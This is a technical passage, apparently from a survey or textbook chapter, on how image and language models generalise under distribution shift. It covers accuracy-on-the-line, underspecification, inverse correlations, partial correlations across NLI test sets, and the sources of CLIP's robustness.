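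A high R² is less useful than it looks for choosing between two similar models. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of predicting accuracy after a shift, gives an example in which a few models with very low accuracy raise R² even though the models' rank order is hard to predict. Miller and colleagues' fits don't depend on a few outliers, but their models cover such a wide range of accuracy that a line can fit well overall while the order of two models one percentage point apart remains uncertain.

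### Why the line appears and what breaks it

To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes these to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction. They consider linear classifiers, which add up the features with weights θ and answer according to the sign of the sum. If θ depends only on the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

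|Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_ordinary)| ≤ (β/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. Moving the data along Δ therefore hardly affects a classifier's predictions, and every such classifier falls close to one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would score about 72%, 82% and 88% after the shift.

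The analysis also shows how classifiers can depart from the line. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose Δ to harm it, which fits the finding that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Pretraining on other data that contain information about Δ can also move a classifier off the line. On the wildlife pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images both groups followed the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for new wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

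The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also break down when a shift changes the pattern of variation in the data, as Gaussian noise does to images. On CIFAR-10 images with this noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This fits Yin and colleagues' explanation of noise training, in which two networks with equal ordinary accuracy can rely on fine detail to very different degrees.

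The simple model does not explain the worst exception, Camelyon17, where the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. The spread remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, and strong augmentation only reduced it.

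### Models that look the same on ordinary data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. The developer then can't tell from ordinary accuracy which of these models the procedure has returned.

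One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. By the standard equations, though, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and about 5% at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early data may return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

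They found the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same settings but different *random seeds*. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They also fine-tuned a much larger network, BiT, 30 times from one pretrained version. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

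| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 ResNet-50 models that had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but differed much more on some corruptions. A model that did well on pixelated pictures did not reliably do well on the other corruptions. The correlations between corruptions were weak, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Because ordinary accuracy barely varied, this is a fairly clean test of whether scores on two shifts agree for some other reason, and they found no sign that they do. But with 50 models, a correlation below about 0.28 could not be distinguished from zero, so a modest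 link is possible. The differences between these models also came from chance, and a deliberate intervention such as noise training can still improve accuracy on several corruptions at once, as Rusak and colleagues found.

The problem also affects systems meant for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. They also built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from DNA, choosing each time between near-duplicate genetic markers. All of these models did about equally well on British participants, and their accuracy on that group was only weakly related to their accuracy on other participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

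Language models can vary in the same way. In *natural language inference*, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned for this task on the MNLI dataset. The copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI questions but differed widely on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that use simple shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "The judge thanked the actor" that the actor thanked the judge.

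### When better ordinary accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

Miller and colleagues studied a limited number of shifts, mostly on well-known image datasets. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, covered many more. They took nine kinds of ImageNet-pretrained network and fine-tuned more than 31,000 of them on 36 image datasets, which gave 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted data. The rising line was only one of four patterns:

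- Shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy.
- The models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments.
- Ordinary accuracy varied, but every model did very badly after the shift.
- There was no clear relationship.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on shifted data fall systematically as ordinary accuracy rose. They therefore advised developers who want robust models to focus on ordinary accuracy.

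It would be worse for the assumption if accuracy on a shifted test set fell as ordinary accuracy rose than if the two were unrelated. If accuracy on shift A rises with ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shift B falls with it, any change that improves ordinary accuracy will help on A and hurt on B.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that accuracy on a new test set can fall as ordinary accuracy rises, and argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because of how they chose their models. They took ten networks pretrained on the Camelyon17 tissue slides with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. Training for one to ten passes through the data, with ten further seeds, gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every pretrained network, longer training raised ordinary accuracy slightly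 but lowered accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

The range of ordinary accuracy among these models was narrow, so they also trained more varied ones. They trained 24 last layers g₁, …, g₂₄ at once and added a penalty for being alike:

L = L_classification + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of layers. The gradient ∇gᵢ measures how layer i's answer changes with each of its input features. The product of two gradients is large when both layers respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes the layers to use different ones. Among these more varied models, accuracy on the new hospital's slides first rose with ordinary accuracy and then clearly fell. The models that did best on the new hospital's slides were not the ones with the highest ordinary accuracy.

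Teney and colleagues then plotted only the normally trained models that had made ten passes over the training data, with all ten pretrained networks on one graph. The falling trend disappeared, leaving the same vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues found. A study that keeps only fully trained models, or only those with the best ordinary accuracy, cannot find a trade-off because it excludes the models that have lower ordinary accuracy but do better on the new test set.

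They also show how a trade-off can arise in a simple regression on core features and shortcuts, which are copies of the answer with noise added. The amount of noise depends on the setting. If the noise is small in training, the fitted model gives the shortcuts a lot of weight, and that weight adds error if the noise is much larger after the shift. They prove that with a big enough change in the noise, adding one more shortcut feature lowers the ordinary error and raises the shifted error. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy negative.

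Teney and colleagues found falling trends to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. In published results, they also found a clear falling trend on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts, and a rising trend in question answering experiments with milder shifts. From this, they informally suggest that very mild shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, give a rising line. Larger shifts, they suggest, turn more features into shortcuts, so the line can break up or fall, and no model does well after extreme shifts. They say it is hard to estimate how common falling trends are. Their clearest evidence comes from simple classifiers on top of frozen networks, so the effect could differ in networks trained in full.

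### Test sets and averages that hide failures

Even when accuracy on a new test set reliably rises with ordinary accuracy, the pattern may reflect the test set more than the models. A good test of reliance on a shortcut needs data in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example in which the training pictures usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. That model would look robust if it were tested on new photographs of cows in other green fields.

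Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks leave out harmful changes in shortcuts, even though they are meant to measure the effect of such changes. They attribute two results on these benchmarks to this omission: ordinary training often beats methods designed for robustness, and models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy. If they are right, agreement between two such test sets doesn't show that a model would also handle a shift that reverses a shortcut.

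A test set's average score can also hide harmful shifts within it. Suppose models with higher ordinary accuracy do better on 60% of the examples in a shifted set and worse on the other 40%. One model, with 80% ordinary accuracy, scores 60% on the first group and 50% on the second, which is 56% overall. Another, with 90% ordinary accuracy, scores 80% and 40%, which is 64% overall. On a graph, the second model would be higher up the usual rising line, although it is 10 points worse on 40% of the data.

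Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of widely used benchmarks in which higher ordinary accuracy predicted lower accuracy on shifted data. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted test set. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them on data from another. They then used a gradient-based method, OODSelect, to search for examples that the models with the highest ordinary accuracy tended to get wrong. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so as not to confuse a harmful shortcut with a picture that is simply hard.

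A search like this would find a few such examples by chance in almost any dataset, but chance is unlikely to explain subsets this large whose examples are similar in meaning. The subsets were selected because good models fail on them, so they show that opposite trends exist within a benchmark, but not how often a deployed system would meet such cases.

### What a second shifted test set adds

If ordinary accuracy is an incomplete guide, a developer might test a model on one shifted test set to learn how it will do on another. Wenzel and colleagues measured how much this helps. For each pair of ordinary and shifted test sets, they fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy and took the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Then they checked which other measurements of a model correlated with its residuals.

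Accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures and accuracy under adversarial attack both correlated strongly with accuracy on the natural shifts, but ordinary accuracy explained most of that correlation. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was a somewhat more useful predictor for models trained on artificial images, such as clip art or simulations, and tested on real photographs.

Accuracy on other natural shifts was much more useful. Where a task had several shifted datasets, Wenzel and colleagues predicted a model's accuracy on one from its average accuracy on the others. For a network fine-tuned on photographs, for example, they might predict accuracy on sketches from its average on paintings and clip art. This average was the best predictor they tested, and it added significant information beyond ordinary accuracy. They call it the most reliable of the ways they tried to choose a model.

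This is the best evidence that scores on different natural shifts agree for reasons other than ordinary accuracy, but those reasons are less clear. The nine kinds of network differed in design and pretraining, and some may have started with features that are useful on almost any picture. A network's accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning was also among the strongest predictors of the residuals. Part of the agreement may therefore come from some networks starting out better, an effect that adjusting for accuracy on the new task does not remove. The agreement is still useful to someone choosing between pretrained networks, but it doesn't show that making one network more robust to sketches would make it more robust to paintings.

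### Partial correlations between language test sets

To remove differences between starting networks as well, one can follow a single model while it trains. Boglioni and colleagues did this with language models fine-tuned for natural language inference. They used two families of openly available models, OPT, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and OLMo2, with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model either on SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, or on MNLI, whose pairs cover ten genres of written and spoken English. Fine-tuning used only 128, 64 or 32 examples. The dataset that they did not train on became a test set, along with six others:

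- *SciTail* comes from multiple-choice science exams.
- *WNLI* tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.
- *RTE* is a general inference test.
- *HANS* contains cases where simple shortcuts fail.
- *PAWS* consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "trains from Paris to Rome" and "trains from Rome to Paris".
- *ANLI* contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models.

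The researchers removed all pairs labelled neutral, because datasets apply that label differently. The models then only have to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the largest models over three runs with 128 training examples, measured at the point in training where ordinary accuracy was highest.

| Test set | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI |
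|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 | 98.0 | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing. Testing it only on MNLI would have suggested that it generalised well. The two models trained on SNLI scored within two points of each other on SNLI, MNLI and RTE, but OPT was 16 points better on SciTail and 20 points worse on PAWS. Some of these averages are unstable. The SNLI score for OLMo2 32B trained on MNLI has a spread of about 25 points either way across the three runs.

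Comparing whole models in this way still mixes together size, pretraining and ordinary accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues therefore computed *partial correlations* within the training of each model:

1. At many points during fine-tuning, they saved a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) and measured its ordinary score sₜ and its score on each shifted test set d.
2. For each test set, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the shifted score from the ordinary score.
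3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get the residual eₜ = (score on d) − f_d(sₜ). A positive residual means that the checkpoint did better on d than its ordinary score would suggest.
4. For each pair of test sets, they computed the correlation between the two series of residuals.

The same steps work on the four invented classifiers, using a straight line for the curve:

| Ordinary score | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
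|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 69 | 66 | +3 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 71 | 74 | −3 |

The raw scores on test sets A and B have a correlation of 0.79, but the partial correlation, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is −1. Whenever a classifier does better on A than its ordinary accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on B. This example is extreme, but it shows that scores on two test sets can be strongly correlated despite a complete trade-off at any given ordinary accuracy.

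In the real models, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. Partial correlations were strongly positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change with the model or the training set. Larger models did not have stronger partial correlations, and neither SNLI nor MNLI produced consistently higher ones. Straight-line fits gave similar results. Boglioni and colleagues concluded that claims about generalisation need several shifted test sets.

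The experiment covers only one language task, and its largest models had 30 and 32 billion parameters. Some of the test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data. The researchers' checks for this were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not simply memorised the test sets.

Several scores were also close to chance. OPT 30B got about half the questions right on WNLI and PAWS whichever dataset it trained on. If a model never learns a task, changes in its score during training are mostly noise and won't reliably correlate with its scores on other test sets. Some of the missing agreement may reflect models that had learned too little from 128 examples to have any robustness that could transfer. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so their scores tend to drift together, and two drifting series can correlate strongly by chance, either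 positively or negatively. OPT's shifted scores swung up and down during training, while OLMo2's were steadier.

These correlations don't show what an intervention would do. If a developer trained a model on extra examples to improve its HANS score, the effect on its PAWS score could be larger or smaller than the fluctuations during training suggest. Still, the results make it risky to judge the effect on PAWS from HANS alone.

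## Image models trained on hundreds of millions of web images

None of the interventions on ImageNet classifiers helped on every natural shift, and Taori and colleagues found only small gains on ImageNetV2 even from larger and more varied training data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It was far more accurate on several natural shifts than earlier models with the same ordinary accuracy. CLIP was the strongest early example of one change that helps on almost every shift, and researchers have since tried to find out which differences from earlier models were responsible. They have also asked whether the test pictures were still unfamiliar to a model trained on so much of the web.

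### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training moves a picture's numbers closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the task is to pick which of 32,768 captions belongs to a given picture.

Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty for picture i is

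Lᵢ = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a scaling number. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. If there were only three captions, with similarities of 0.3 for the right one and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, and τ were 0.1, that probability would be about 67%. Training applies the same penalty in the other direction, where the model has to find the right picture for each caption. Researchers call this kind of training *contrastive*.

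CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the text most similar to the picture. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model uses no labelled examples from the test dataset.

The table compares OpenAI's best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. The last column shows CLIP's results after OpenAI fitted a new final layer using ImageNet's labelled photographs.

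| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) | Change in CLIP after fitting to ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 | −1.9 |

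The two models have the same ordinary accuracy, so it can't explain these gains. The gain on ImageNet-A is inflated, because the set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. The gain on ImageNetV2 is the smallest but may be the most surprising. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that no earlier technique had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, despite years of work.

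Fitting one layer of CLIP to ImageNet raised its ordinary accuracy by more than nine points. Most of that gain carried over to ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but accuracy fell on the other four test sets, so improvement on one distribution shift clearly did not predict improvement on the others. OpenAI conjectures that models do well on a benchmark partly by fitting that benchmark, much like a student who studies only past exam papers. Fine-tuning the whole model also reduces its robustness, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuned CLIP models remain more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

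### Separating the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and kind of its training images, the captions, the contrastive loss and the use of text to name the classes. OpenAI had already found that the network's architecture and size did not affect its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested most of the other possible explanations for that robustness one at a time.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether CLIP's robustness comes from learning from captions instead of labels. The test required pictures with both, so the paper recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures that came from the photo site Flickr. A photograph labelled "payphone", for example, had the title "A Phone Call at Night". The paper then trained one network on these pictures with the captions,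 as CLIP does, and the same kind of network with the labels. On most of the natural shifts, the two had about the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's own text network, which had learned from all 400 million pairs, raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

They also ran the opposite experiment, removing language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They took a network pretrained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than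 networks trained on ImageNet.

The remaining candidate causes had little effect. Training on ImageNet pictures with other contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness. Rewording the class descriptions sometimes raised it, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. For the number of pictures, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that the size of a random sample does not change effective robustness.

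They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the pictures it trained on. Captions help indirectly, by letting developers collect a great variety of pictures without paying people to label them. Most of the networks in these experiments scored below 50% on ImageNet, so the conclusion depends on the same patterns holding for much more accurate models.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) seems to disagree with Fang and colleagues. It compared published models and counted a model as robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy after a shift. Only three models passed on natural shifts. All three had trained on pictures paired with text, so the paper lists such training among the requirements for robustness. But all three had also trained on at least 400 million web pictures. Fang and colleagues' experiments can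 separate the effect of the text from the effect of the web pictures, which a comparison of finished models can't do.

### Different web sources help with different shifts

To compare sources of training images, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models separately on six sources, using 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. The sources were Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

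No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same result.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on half Flickr and half LAION images, and its effective robustness was between those of models trained on either source alone. This was also true when they used all 30 million images instead of 15 million, so the model did not combine the strengths of both sources. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave almost the same result.

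They explain this with a simplified model in which every dataset has a direction θ, along which its two classes differ, and a number ρ, which measures how large the difference is compared with the noise. Let θ₁ and ρ₁ describe the ordinary test set, θ₂ and ρ₂ the shifted one, and θ the training data. On the probit scale, models trained on the same data then lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

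[cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁].

The slope depends on how closely the direction of the training data matches that of each test set, not on the number of training examples or the training method.

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary test set points at 0° and the shifted one at 60°, with equal ρ. A source at 0° gives a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5, and a source at 30° gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture of the two points at 15° and has a slope of about 0.73. A model with 90% accuracy on the ordinary test set would have 74% accuracy on the shifted one if trained on the first source, 90% if trained on the second and 83% if trained on the mixture.

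Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each data source on several shifts and using more data from the better ones. Filtering can also help. LAION's makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard pairs whose picture and text did not match well, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, filtering with a more robust model raises the slope. Dilution is compatible with CLIP's broad gains, since a mixture can beat ImageNet on every shift without being the best choice for any of them.

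### When more pretraining data does help

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), studied the more common case in which developers pretrain a network on one dataset and then fine-tune it for another task. They varied the pretraining data, fine-tuned the networks to name the animal in wildlife camera photographs, and measured effective robustness to photographs from cameras in new places.

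The number of pretraining pictures mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 pictures was no better than training from scratch on the 129,000 wildlife pictures, while 25,000 already gave a noticeable gain, and more gave a larger one. Other changes mattered much less:

- Using four times as many classes with a quarter as many pictures in each made no difference.
- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered robustness slightly. Even with only 5 classes, most of them very broad, pretrained networks were clearly more robust than those trained from scratch.
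- Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the task involved only animals.
- Computer-generated fractal patterns helped less than the same number of real pictures, but they still helped.

This is consistent with the finding that dataset size does not affect effective robustness, because the two results measure different things. In the earlier experiments, training on a smaller random sample produced a less accurate model on the same line. Here the pretrained network is only a starting point for fine-tuning. A network pretrained on few images contributes little, so the fine-tuned model ends up close to one trained from scratch.

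The wildlife result may also not apply to other tasks. Ramanujan and colleagues chose the wildlife dataset because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved robustness most there. Miller and colleagues had found no such benefit on satellite images.

### Transfer or coverage

CLIP's gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may show *coverage*, meaning that its training data already included pictures like those in the tests, rather than transfer. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so both tests differ from what a network trained on it has seen. CLIP trained on images from the web, which is full of drawings, logos and cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same worry about Instagram pictures.

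Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found some support for this suspicion in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, a public dataset on which others had trained a copy of CLIP, and measured how similar two pictures are by comparing the numbers a CLIP model assigns to them. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with nothing similar in its training data.

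They then tested whether these pictures were the cause. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the test picture than that. By this measure, the test sets were then no more similar to LAION than to ImageNet. Doing this for six test sets together removed about 12 million of the 200 million pictures in the deduplicated dataset. CLIP models retrained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some tests, but their overall performance remained high. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

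However, deleting the pictures most like the test sketches does not delete sketches in general. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. The classifiers were strict enough that about 98% of the pictures they put in a category belonged there. They found that at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions. The reduced dataset from 2023 still contained about 12 million of them.

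The team then collected 57 million LAION pictures that the classifier identified as natural images and trained CLIP on those alone. This model did noticeably worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-domain). This slightly overstates their results, because they also found that training on one style gives some ability on the other. When they trained on mixtures of natural images and renditions, effective robustness on each style changed gradually with the proportions, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

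If CLIP were robust in general, it should also do better on artificial distortions. The 2022 meta-analysis measured what share of its ordinary accuracy each model kept under natural and artificial shifts.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Share kept, natural shifts (%) | Share kept, artificial shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million pictures, no captions | 88.3 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
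| CLIP, large transformer | 75.5 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 70.7 | 39.9 |

In both pairs, the CLIP model kept more of its accuracy than its counterpart under natural shifts and less under artificial ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP generally improved on comparable standard models only under natural shifts. Later web-trained models may score highly on ImageNet-C because, again, their training data covered similar images, as *LAION-C* argues. OpenAI reported that CLIP generalised poorly to pictures its training data did not cover. For example, zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people.

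Coverage of the test images can't explain all of the gains in robustness, though. Pretraining on chairs and teapots, or even on fractals, made Ramanujan and colleagues' networks more robust to new wildlife cameras, although neither covers the animals those cameras photograph. General visual features seem to transfer to some extent, but handling a particular style well depends heavily on having seen that style.

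If CLIP's score on sketches comes from seeing many sketches in training, it is little help in predicting how CLIP will do on images that rarely appear on the web, such as a new kind of medical scan. The source of the score hardly matters to someone who only wants a good classifier of drawings, because a model that has seen many drawings will do well on them.

### Which pictures count as ordinary

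CLIP's effective robustness also depends on the choice of ImageNet as the ordinary test set. Shi and colleagues showed that a model looks more robust when the ordinary test set comes from a different source than its training data, as it does for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for duplicates and found that ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 2.67% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, while LAION has near-duplicates of only 0.14%. The test images are therefore closer to the training data of ImageNet networks than to CLIP's, which inflates CLIP's effective robustness.

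Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for models trained on general web data. They therefore measure the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, whatever the model was trained on. This measure is usable for these models, but Shi and colleagues' objection still applies because someone has to choose the two sets.

CLIP's 51-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R is a difference in raw accuracy, so it does not depend on the choice of ordinary test set. That choice does affect how much of the lead one can attribute to a general ability to handle shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* limits its analysis to five ImageNet shifts on which, according to the paper, most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than networks trained on labels.

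### Small changes to easy questions

The strongest current models can both classify pictures and answer questions about them, and they score close to 100% on many tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still score this well when a question changes slightly. The benchmark, which Google published that November, has 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

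The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each variant is a very small distribution shift, much smaller than the one from photographs to sketches.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they succeeded at least once on every family of variants. When a model had to be right on every try at every variant in a family, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

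Random error explains some of this gap. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Occasional random mistakes could therefore produce a gap of this size, so a score of 85.8% doesn't show that rewording a question causes the best models to fail. The much larger gaps among weaker models still matter to anyone who relies on those models, because one correct answer is poor evidence that the model will answer a close variant correctly.

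How the questions were selected also makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. ImageNet-A has the same bias, although it used a single network as the filter instead of a panel of models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months.

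Models still struggle most with pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less on picture questions than on text and symbols.

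## Removing one misleading cue while others remain

A model trained on broad data encounters fewer unfamiliar pictures, but it can still rely on shortcuts, features that stop predicting the right answer after a shift. A developer who removes one shortcut has to check how the model uses the others.

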